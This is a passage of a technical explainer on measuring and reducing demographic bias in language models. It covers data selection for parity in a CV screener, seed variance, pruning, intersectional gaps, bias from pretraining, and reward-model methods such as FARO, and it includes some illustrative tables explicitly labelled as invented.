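2. Build four controls: the full pool, a random 4,000, 4,000 chosen for accuracy, and a matched random 4,000. The accuracy scores use the same method and evaluation cases as the parity scores. The matched subset takes as many examples from each cluster as the parity subset does, but picks them at random within the cluster.
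3. Fine-tune the same starting model on each dataset with several random seeds, drawing new random subsets each time.
4. Measure balanced accuracy, both groups' positive prediction rates and the signed gap on the test cases.
5. Repeat the comparison with a model from another family.

Some invented results illustrate how to read the comparison:

| Training data | Balanced accuracy | Men's rate | Women's rate | Signed gap |
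|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 80% | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Random | 77% | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Chosen for accuracy | 79% | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Matched random | 77% | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Chosen for parity | 78% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The gap is 0.10 smaller with the selected dataset than with the full pool, but the parity scores don't account for all of that reduction. Selecting for accuracy removes half of it, and choosing particular examples within each cluster adds only the last 0.03. Random deletion also achieved most of the improvement in one of Recasens and colleagues' tests, as did accuracy scores in FairShap's experiment with faces.

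The small subsets should all get the same number of training steps, because a barely trained model keeps most of the gap it started with. Matching the full pool's step count is harder, because one epoch on 70,000 instructions takes as many steps as 17.5 epochs on 4,000, and a language model might memorise the 4,000 examples by then. Training on the full pool in the usual way is more practical, with the result treated as what users would get without data selection.

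These runs test one selected dataset. Testing the selection method also requires repeating the scoring, since Shapley scores can change a lot between runs.

### How many training runs

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) used six random seeds to fine-tune a speech-recognition model built on a language model. On held-out recordings similar to the training data, the six word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from another source, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on the first set of recordings did worst on this one.

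Gaps between groups varied too. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rates in another test set, the six models' error rates spanned 4.68 points. Resampling the test recordings for one model gave a 95% interval only 1.76 points wide, so a bootstrap on a single run misses most of the variation between runs. A larger and more varied training set reduced the effect of the seed but did not remove it.

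This evidence comes from speech recognition, where the gaps were in error rates. The evidence for text is thinner. Ginjala and colleagues cite an earlier study of toxic-comment classifiers in which changing the seed alone could move a model from the best to the worst trade-off between fairness and performance. By contrast, *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) reports that a bias measure for fine-tuned Llama models had a standard deviation of only 0.003 across three seeds. That measure is based on the models' internal representations, and decisions are probably less stable because a small change can move an applicant across the cut-off. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare for large models because of their cost.

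A rough calculation gives the number of seeds needed. If the gap has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between seeds, detecting a true difference of $d$ between two datasets with 80% probability takes about

$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs per dataset, using the usual 5% significance level. With $\sigma = 0.02$, a difference of 0.05 takes three runs and a difference of 0.03 takes seven. Both figures are slightly low, because the formula assumes that $\sigma$ is known. A few pilot runs estimate it only crudely.

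### What ordinary pruning does to groups

A pruning method can perform well on average and still remove whole classes from the data. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) compared pruning methods on image datasets. Dynamic Uncertainty, one of these methods, gave arguably the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes, but it deleted some classes entirely when it kept only 10% of the data.

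DRoP keeps a larger share of the classes on which a preliminary model makes more errors. If $r_k$ is the model's accuracy on class $k$, DRoP keeps a share of that class proportional to $1 - r_k$. Suppose two classes have 1,000 images each and error rates of 10% and 30%. To keep half of the images, DRoP randomly picks 250 from the first class and 750 from the second. Halving CIFAR-100 this way raised the worst class's accuracy from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by less than 6%.

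Random selection within classes was important to this result. When Vysogorets and colleagues kept the class proportions from other pruning methods but chose the images at random, worst-class accuracy often improved on the original methods. This is a good reason to include the matched random subset in a parity test, since the proportions may account for most of any improvement.

*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers ten datasets in which an irrelevant feature correlates with the label. In Waterbirds, 95% of the training photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so a classifier can learn to recognise the water. Eight datasets contain images and two contain text, which the researchers classified with BERT. The table shows the accuracy for the worst-off combination of label and feature after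 keeping 40% of the data. "Hardest" and "easiest" refer to two kinds of difficulty score, one based on the errors of a model trained on the data and the other on distances between embeddings.

| Selection | Waterbirds (images) | CivilComments (text) | MultiNLI (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2% | 77.4% | 60.5% |
| Random, equal groups | 83.3% | 72.0% | 57.6% |
| Hardest, by error | 74.6% | 63.0% | 46.0% |
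| Easiest, by error | 30.2% | 43.2% | 46.0% |
| Hardest, by embedding | 50.9% | 77.8% | 55.2% |
| Easiest, by embedding | 37.1% | 79.3% | 58.3% |

Balancing the groups helped a lot on Waterbirds, an image dataset, but on both text datasets it did worse than a random subset. Choosing by error did even worse. The image results therefore did not predict the text results.

A less biased subset does not guarantee a better model. When Dharmasiri and colleagues kept very little data, the hardest examples formed the least biased subsets but often produced classifiers with poor worst-group accuracy. Even with the same number of examples from every group, choosing the hardest ones gave results similar to or worse than choosing at random. Evaluating the selected data therefore requires training a model on it, not just counting the groups in it.

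Pruning can also work better than training on the full dataset. *RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026) chooses a new subset in every epoch and gives a larger share of it to classes with a high loss. On CelebA, where one hair-colour class makes up 85% of the photographs, training on 10% of the data per epoch raised worst-class accuracy from 90.1% to 91.2%. Hassan and colleagues attribute the gain to removing mostly majority-class examples, which makes the task more balanced. On CIFAR-10, which is already balanced, the same amount of pruning lowered worst-class accuracy from 91.1% to 85.1%. Because the subset keeps changing, RCAP doesn't produce a fixed dataset that could be published or reused with another model.

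Most of this evidence concerns worst-class or worst-group accuracy on images, and no experiment measured demographic parity in a language model. Maximizing worst-group accuracy can conflict with parity, because even a perfectly accurate model violates parity when base rates differ between groups.

### How failures show

Four failures are easy to miss in a single summary number. The gaps in the table are invented, and the model's signed gap before selection is 0.15.

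| Failure | What the measurements look like |
|---|---|
| Overfitting to the evaluation set | Gap of 0.02 on the evaluation cases, 0.09 on the test cases |
| Reversed gap | Absolute gap of 0.08, signed gap of −0.08 |
| Gain on templates only | Gap of 0.01 on template sentences, 0.14 on real CVs |
| Gain in one model only | Gap of 0.04 in the model used for selection, 0.14 in another |

Overfitting happens even when the scores have no flaws. Suppose an engineer tries 20 subsets that all have a true gap of 0.08, and the measured gaps vary around that value with a standard deviation of 0.02. The smallest measured gap will average about 0.04. The engineer will choose that subset, but its gap on fresh cases will still be about 0.08. For the same reason, the test cases should be used only once, after the choice is final.

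When signed gaps are averaged over seeds, gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. Two runs with gaps of +0.08 and −0.08 average to zero, although neither model achieves demographic parity. Averaging the absolute gaps avoids this but removes the direction, so the results need to include the signed gap for every run.

A large gain in parity on templates with little change on real CVs suggests that the model has learned to ignore names but still penalises something else, such as career breaks. Positive prediction rates for each group will also show whether parity improved only because the favoured group's rate fell.

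### Transfer to another model

He and colleagues found that subsets chosen for accuracy with LLaMA-7B also helped related models. A parity gain need not transfer, because it depends on each model's starting gap. Suppose the selected data shifts the signed gap by −0.15. A model that starts at +0.15 reaches parity, but one that starts at +0.05 ends at −0.10, a larger gap in the opposite direction. The same data could improve the accuracy of both. Results of the transfer test therefore have to include each model's signed gap before and after training, and each model needs its own controls.

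*Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) provides some encouraging evidence from images. It describes a way to compress a dataset into a few synthetic images while keeping groups comparable. The researchers made the images with one neural network and trained three others on them. In every case, accuracy was higher and the difference between groups with the same label was smaller than with ordinary compression. However, those networks started from scratch, whereas pretrained language models already have biases, which may differ between models.

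Results for DRoP are less consistent. Pruning half of CIFAR-100 raised worst-class accuracy by almost ten points with the VGG-19 network. Hassan and colleagues tested a class-ratio method from the DRoP team with ResNet-18, and worst-class accuracy was 55% with the full data and 54% after the same amount of pruning. The training set-ups also differed, so the network may not be the only cause, but an engineer cannot assume that a gain for one group will hold with a different model.

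### Groups defined by sex and race together

A model can satisfy parity for sex and for race and still treat their combinations very differently. Suppose it shortlists these applicants:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 90 of 200 |
| Black | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 90 of 200 |
| Both races | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 180 of 400 |

Men and women have the same positive prediction rate, 45%, and so do white and Black applicants. But the model shortlists white men twice as often as white women, a problem researchers call fairness gerrymandering. Selecting data with one parity score for sex and another for race would not fix this, since both scores are already perfect.

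*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about pairs of people. On questions that combined race with social class and gave enough information to answer, a subgroup version of the parity score was only 0.02 or 0.03 for every model. But a second measure implies that Gemini 2.0 Flash gave some subgroups the favourable answer about three times as often as others.

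The first score looks good partly because it multiplies each subgroup's deviation from the average by the subgroup's share of the cases. A subgroup that makes up 4% of the cases and gets the favourable answer 50 percentage points less often than average would have a weighted deviation of only 0.02. For pruning, the unweighted difference between the highest and lowest subgroup rates is safer.

Some gaps between combinations of identities need no separate remedy. If being a woman lowers an applicant's chance by 10 points and being Black lowers it by another 10, closing those two gaps also closes the 20-point gap between Black women and white men. Only an interaction, an effect beyond the sum of the two, would remain. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) looked for interactions in 13 open language models by asking them to rate the personalities of 10,000 invented Indian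 people. Of 738 pairs of identities, such as transgender and heterosexual, 3.0% showed an interaction on average. The usual test, which checks whether a combination differs from the average by more than either identity alone, flagged 7.1%, and the two methods mostly flagged different pairs.

In every model, the strongest interactions were between gender identity and sexual orientation. Interactions thus seem uncommon but real. The ratings covered traits such as anxiety, so the figures may not apply to decisions such as shortlisting.

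Adding a second attribute can also change which model looks best. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added one or more attributes to existing fairness questions, so that "a woman" might become "an Asian woman". The ranking of ten language models often changed. To check whether this was just the effect of an extra word, the study also tested the neutral word "standing" on five of the models. On one task, "standing" changed the average F1 score by −0.008, while "Black" changed it by +0.102. These tasks measure bias recognition and stereotyping, but a neutral word is also a useful control for any test that edits CVs.

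Testing combinations of attributes requires more cases. If 500 cases per group give an acceptable standard error, four combinations of sex and race need 2,000 cases, instead of the 1,000 needed for two groups. An engineer who cannot collect that many should say which combinations remain untested.

### Choosing the test data

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, describe four sources of fairness data, each with its own weakness:

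| Source | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | Precise control over what changes | Little variety in the language |
| Natural text | Resembles real use | Already contains society's biases, which are hard to separate from the model's |
| Crowdsourced text | Many examples and viewpoints | Uneven quality, and annotators' own biases |
| AI-generated text | Easy to produce and control | Less rich and less unpredictable than natural text |

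A good test of a CV screener combines real applications from the intended employer, real applications from another employer or year, and pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. The pairs test whether the model reacts to the name, and the real applications show the gap between demographic groups that applicants would experience. A general benchmark that wasn't used to select the data can measure any loss of overall ability.

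The task must also produce enough decisions to compare. Some BBQ questions give too little information, so the correct answer is "unknown". On such questions about race and gender, five of the six models that Boufaied and colleagues tested chose "unknown" at least 99% of the time. Their parity scores were close to zero but were based on very few decisions.

Real applications can be unrepresentative too, for example if a company kept only the CVs of people it interviewed. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) explains that performance measured on a selected population, whether overall or for each subgroup, generally will not hold in the full population. A small gap among interviewees is therefore weak evidence about the gap among all applicants.

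### What to publish with the dataset

Another team should be able to rebuild the subset and check the result. That requires:

- the identifiers and scores of all examples in the pool, including the rejected ones
- the code, the random seeds and the exact version of the model that produced the scores
- the value function, including the positive outcome, the cut-off, the weight on accuracy and the treatment of unusable answers
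- the source of the evaluation and test cases, and the number in each group and combination of groups
- the number of subsets and settings tried before the final choice
- balanced accuracy and each group's positive prediction, true positive and false positive rates, for every seed and every control
- the results for every other model tested, including those where the gap widened.

If privacy law prevents the team from sharing group labels, it can still publish the counts and rates. The team should also name the model, the task and the groups for which the dataset narrowed the gap, since the same dataset may widen the gap in a different model.

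## Limits in open-ended generation and pretraining

The parity objective suits a model that makes the same yes-or-no decision about many people, such as a CV screener, because its positive prediction rates are easy to define. A general assistant writes essays, code and advice, and some of what it writes, such as a wedding speech, has no positive outcome to count. The survey *Fairness in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that existing group measures depend on class labels, which generated text lacks.

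### Parity between users, or between people in the text

*Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) takes strict group fairness to mean that an assistant gives identical responses to every group of library users. Researchers can test this by sending the same question under different names. But in real use, groups ask different questions, and sometimes the answers ought to differ.

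*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a general-purpose model cannot be fair across all its uses. Removing information about gender or pregnancy to make lending fairer would damage other uses, because pregnancy can be essential to a medical decision and an email about a real situation may make no sense without the genders of the people in it. There is also no identifiable population on which to measure an assistant's parity gap. The argument is conceptual rather than mathematical, and it does not rule out parity in one particular use, such as shortlisting. But an engineer who has selected data for that use cannot call the resulting assistant fair in general.

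The other possibility is to compare the people who appear in the text, which requires a target. In hiring, the engineer compares the men's rate with the women's, but when a model invents chief executives, the share of women among them has to match some outside figure. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six frontier models to create an American CEO, 30 times each, and 77% to 100% of the characters were women. The target could be women's share of actual American chief executives (33.0%), their share of residents (49.8%), or an equal split (50%).

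These six models exceed all three figures. But if a model wrote about women 40% of the time, a target of 33% would favour training examples that lower that share, while a target of 50% would favour examples that raise it.

Zheng and colleagues choose the resident population as the target and argue that matching the current workforce needs its own justification, such as wanting to simulate that workforce. They also measured the distance between generated characters and population figures for race, religion and sexual orientation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing those figures with equal shares across categories changed the distance by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, depending on the model. A score for generated text can therefore depend heavily on the choice of target, which the data cannot supply.

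### What the substitute scores miss

An engineer can still get a number from free text by running a classifier on it. In *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026), another library study, a classifier predicts the user's group from the model's reply. Accuracy near chance means the classifier found no systematic difference. But it works from word frequencies, so it can miss differences in meaning and pick up harmless ones, such as "Ms" instead of "Mr". The study treats it as a first screen, not a sufficient test. Even a clear difference does not show which group got the better reply.

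A classifier that labels each reply favourable or unfavourable would show which group gets more favourable replies, but it discards most of the text. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research on career advice in which hedging, politeness and negative sentiment differed between groups. Two replies could both advise seeking promotion and get the same label, even if one gave three paragraphs of warnings first. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) instead compares long answers claim by claim and tests whether they differ more between groups than within them. This method could detect the extra warnings, though someone would still have to judge whether they are a disadvantage.

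The constant-prediction trap also applies to comparisons of text quality between groups, because uniformly poor text has a small gap. *FairLLaVA* (2026), a method for assistants that describe images, therefore divides average quality by one plus the gap. Quality of 0.80 with a gap of 0.10 scores 0.73, while quality of 0.40 with no gap scores 0.40. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) separates the quality of generated biographies into how closely they resemble real ones and how much of the real variety they cover. A model could do equally well for men and women on both measures and still shortlist more men.

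Reward models give every answer a numerical score. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) defines demographic parity as equal average reward across groups. Eight reward models scored 2,000 research abstracts from each of eight academic fields. Every model's average scores differed significantly across fields, with differences between at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields. The groups were fields of study, not protected attributes.

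A difference in average reward between groups that ask different questions may have no practical effect. Developers commonly train reward models on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Adding five points to the reward for every answer to one prompt changes none of those comparisons, and would not change what a language model learns from the rewards. A more informative test would measure how much more reward "shortlist" gets than "reject", and compare that margin between men and women. Still, *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning and Large Language Models* (Song, 2025) found that reward bias can pass into a fine-tuned model, in this case the small language model Phi-1.5.

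The probability that a model gives to an existing text requires no generated answer at all. Researchers usually convert it to perplexity. For a text $t$ of $L$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(t) = P(t)^{-1/L}.$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. An engineer could compare the model's perplexity on texts by or about different groups. But a text can be hard to predict because of its subject or style, and low perplexity does not in itself benefit anyone, since stereotypes, for example, can be very predictable.

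### Bias that comes from pretraining

Selecting fine-tuning data changes only the final stage of a model's training. Pretraining may have included millions of pages in which most surgeons are men, and a few thousand instructions about recipes and spreadsheets do little to weaken that association. Selection also cannot supply examples that the pool lacks. If no subset narrows a gap of 0.15 by more than 0.03, selection cannot bring the gap below 0.12.

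The most direct demographic evidence comes from *How far can bias go?* (2024), which compares OLMo 7B with a sample of its pretraining data. Across occupations, the gender proportions in the base model's output correlated strongly with those in the data. In the instruction-tuned versions, bias varied with the generation settings. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested models on working out whom a pronoun refers to, and found correlations of at least 0.94 between gender bias in pretrained models and in the same models after prompting. Fine-tuning can change a model more than a prompt can, so this result is weaker evidence about data selection.

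*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* swapped instruction datasets between pretrained models. After tuning, models that shared pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. But the paper measured cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement, not differences in how models treat groups.

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studies harmless preferences, such as always choosing the monarch when asked for a random butterfly. It calls such a bias deep if it persists when the question appears in other everyday situations, and shallow if it does not. In Olmo-3-7B, supervised fine-tuning raised the share of questions with a shallow bias from 8.0% to 25.0%, but the share with a deep bias only from 9.8% to 10.8%. Deep biases thus seem to come mostly from pretraining.

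They then fine-tuned the model further on varied answers to 60 of the questions. Deep biases fell by 4.5 points and shallow ones by 10.3, so Vo and colleagues conclude that deep biases are harder to remove. But the relative reductions are almost identical, at 42% and 41%. Fine-tuning can apparently weaken biases from pretraining when its examples directly contradict them. The researchers wrote these examples for that purpose, whereas data selection depends on finding suitable ones in the pool.

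Some biases arise after pretraining. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines biases triggered by a cue in the prompt, such as agreeing with an answer the user suggests. Pretrained models almost never showed these biases, and alignment tuning strengthened the corresponding internal signal three- to fivefold. An engineer should therefore measure the gap in both the base and tuned models before deciding where to intervene.

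### Ten models and the texts of political parties

*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) compares five base models with their instruction-tuned versions. One of its datasets contains sentences from the European Parliament in 21 languages, labelled with the speaker's political group. Lerner and Yvon computed each model's perplexity on the texts from eight groups. The perplexities of the base and tuned versions correlated at 0.97 for Gemma and 0.99 for the other models.

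A correlation shows whether the pattern across parties stayed the same, but not whether the differences grew. The table gives the lowest and highest perplexity among the eight groups, and their ratio.

| Model | Base version | Ratio | Instruction-tuned version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 36.5 to 45.1 | 1.24 | 153.1 to 210.5 | 1.37 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.2 to 21.3 | 1.24 | 30.5 to 39.2 | 1.29 |
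| Qwen3-8B | 14.2 to 17.2 | 1.21 | 21.5 to 26.8 | 1.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.1 to 30.8 | 1.23 | 29.8 to 36.9 | 1.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.7 to 21.7 | 1.23 | 20.4 to 25.2 | 1.24 |

The ratio rose in all five models, though only slightly in the two Llama models. Lerner and Yvon conclude that instruction tuning hardly affects political fairness. Their conclusion holds for the ranking of the parties, but not for the size of the differences in Gemma.

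The differences also seem to have practical consequences. Groups whose texts had higher perplexity tended to get worse translations, even when perplexity was measured on the base model and the tuned model produced the translations. With only eight groups, the individual correlations are imprecise.

The study provides little evidence about demographic groups. Parties differ in their topics as well as their members, and all the texts are formal speeches or manifestos. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts what a group says, not how it makes decisions about the group's members. Most importantly, nobody chose the instruction data to reduce these differences, so the result does not show that data selected for parity would fail. It does show that ordinary instruction tuning left a pattern from pretraining in place, which is a reason to check for the same pattern with sex or race.

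### Changing the pretraining data

If a bias comes from pretraining, the obvious remedy is to change the pretraining data, but comparing existing models is a poor way to find out which data matters because the models differ in other ways too. *A Predictive Factor Analysis of Social Biases and Task-Performance* (Zhou, Camacho-Collados and Bollegala, 2023), for example, covers 39 pretrained BERT-type models that differ in size, training objective, tokenization and language as well as in data.

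In *The Role of Data Selection on the Fairness of Large Language Models*, a project at Purdue University's security research centre, CERIAS, researchers led by Romila Pradhan plan to keep the kind of model fixed, pretraining BERT-style models on corpora with different demographic and representational properties. They will measure fairness after pretraining and again after fine-tuning on a task, which should show how much of any improvement survives fine-tuning. They have published no results on the project page. Even good results would apply first to classifiers, since BERT-style models fill in missing words rather than hold conversations.

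Two earlier papers give some reason for optimism. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) reports that pretraining RoBERTa on text with altered demographic references made it fairer overall without lowering accuracy, although results differed between fairness tests. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reduced bias in a language model, then fine-tuned it on a new task with no further correction. This was effective for classifiers, so later training does not necessarily undo earlier bias reduction.

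Neither study scored individual documents by retraining, and at the scale of a modern corpus nobody could afford to. SHED needed about 500 fine-tunings, each on half of its proxies on average. Doing the same with whole clusters of a pretraining corpus would cost as much as 250 full pretraining runs. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) \approx 8 \times 10^{22}$$

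arithmetic operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 58,000 hours. For 250 runs the total is nearly 15 million chip-hours, and each of the 500 resulting models would still need instruction tuning before it could reliably answer yes or no. Proxies do not solve the problem, because 3,000 web pages are far too few to teach a model language.

Influence scores would require a gradient for every document, which takes about as much computing as one pass of training. A large developer could do this, but the scores do not reliably predict how deleting documents would change a language model. A more realistic approach is to compare a few broad data sources using small models, though a parity gain in a small model may not carry over to a large one.

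### Fairness Aware Reward Optimization

Developers can also leave the data alone and correct the reward model. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* introduces a method called FARO for reward models that learn from pairs of answers, one of which a person preferred. If the rewards are $r_w$ for the preferred answer and $r_l$ for the other, the reward model's probability of agreeing with the person is

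$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}.$$

Ordinary training makes this probability as high as possible. FARO adds the requirement that its average for each group $i$, written $q_i$, stays within a tolerance $\gamma_i$ of a reference group's average:

$$|q_1 - q_i| \le \gamma_i.$$

Each limit has a penalty, and training alternates between improving the reward model and raising the penalties for limits the model still exceeds. Comparing each group with a single reference group takes 19 comparisons for 20 groups, instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair.

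The paper calls this condition demographic parity, by which it means that the reward model agrees with human preferences equally strongly in every group, not that groups receive favourable outcomes at equal rates. If annotators preferred replies that steered women away from engineering, a reward model could satisfy the condition by reproducing those preferences as faithfully as it reproduced annotators' preferences about men. FARO is therefore vulnerable to biased labels, a problem that demographic parity usually avoids.

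Its guarantee is also limited. With high probability, the trained reward model exceeds the fairness limits by at most a small slack, which shrinks with more training rounds and more data from the smallest group. By a further theorem, the unfairness of a language model fine-tuned on the fair reward is at most that of a model fine-tuned on an ordinary reward, plus the slack. This rules out a substantial deterioration but does not guarantee an improvement. A separate bound includes the model's unfairness before this fine-tuning, so bias from pretraining can remain.

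The experiments used three small instruction-tuned models. The table shows results for the parity version of FARO on BBQ questions that give too little information to answer.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bias score before | Bias score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 63.9% | 63.2% | 14.7 | 6.8 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 42.1% | 46.6% | 11.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 59.0% | 59.2% | 11.4 | 9.1 |

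Bias fell in all three models with little or no loss of accuracy. In these tests the reward model itself chose among the multiple-choice answers, so the results do not show how a language model would behave after training on the rewards. On a table of employment data, where the parity gap has its usual meaning, FARO reduced the gap from 0.037 to 0.007 while accuracy rose from 87.7% to 88.9%.

### Reward models for reasoning steps

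A reward model can also be used to guide a language model while it makes a decision. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to judge whether a single step of written reasoning is biased. They generated 255,000 steps from about 4,400 BBQ questions, and GPT-4o-mini labelled 53,500 of them as biased.

For each new decision, the language model writes 32 chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer. A chain's fairness score $r_k$ is the average over its steps, and its vote is weighted in proportion to $e^{r_k/\tau}$. In one example, a chain that treated a defendant's race as irrelevant scored 0.931, and one that used race as a risk factor scored 0.699. The fairer chain's vote counts $e^{0.232/0.2} \approx 3.2$ times as much when $\tau = 0.2$, and the other chain's vote has almost no weight when $\tau = 0.01$.

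The method reduced the gaps in equalized odds and equality of opportunity on all three real datasets when it used reasoning from Llama-3.2-3B. For comments about religion, the equalized-odds gap fell by more than 10 points from above 60, while accuracy rose by about four points. With Mistral-7B, which had supplied no training data, gender disparities in guessing occupations from biographies fell by about a third. Hall and colleagues did not measure demographic parity.

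The labels agreed with human judgements on 75% of a sample, while the human judges agreed with each other on 88%. GPT-4o-mini sometimes flagged a step just for naming a group. The scorer also weights every step equally. In one pair of chains that both mentioned a racial stereotype, the one that relied on it scored slightly higher.

The design has two further limits. If a model rejects everyone with a career break but never mentions sex, its reasoning may look fair. If all 32 chains reach the same answer, no weighting can change it.

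The same idea works for text that contains no decision if the system chooses among several drafts. In *Mitigating Social Bias in English and Urdu Language Models* (2025), selecting drafts with a reward model raised a fairness score for Urdu from 0.755 to 0.96, and usefulness from 0.85 to 0.98. Repeated rewriting raised fairness slightly more, to 0.975, but usefulness was only 0.88, partly because the text became too generic.

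### Choosing and combining the methods

Changing the data is the better option when the bias comes from the fine-tuning pool itself, for instance from thousands of prejudiced hiring decisions. A team has to change the data only once, and other teams can reuse the dataset. Only the evaluation cases need group labels.

FARO needs a group label for every preference pair, either recorded or inferred. It makes more sense when the output is open-ended, the developer already trains with a reward model, and the preferences are trustworthy but the reward model learns them better for some groups than for others. Scoring reasoning steps suits an organisation that cannot retrain its model but can read its reasoning. Generating 32 reasoning chains for each decision may be acceptable for bail recommendations but too expensive for moderating millions of comments.

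The methods can work together, and *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* recommends using FARO alongside data filtering. An engineer could select the instruction data, train on a fair reward, and reweight the reasoning for the most serious decisions. But as Anthis and colleagues point out, combining two fair models does not guarantee a fair system. Two corrections can also push the gap past zero, as two clusters can, so the engineer has to measure the signed gap on the complete system's decisions after every stage.
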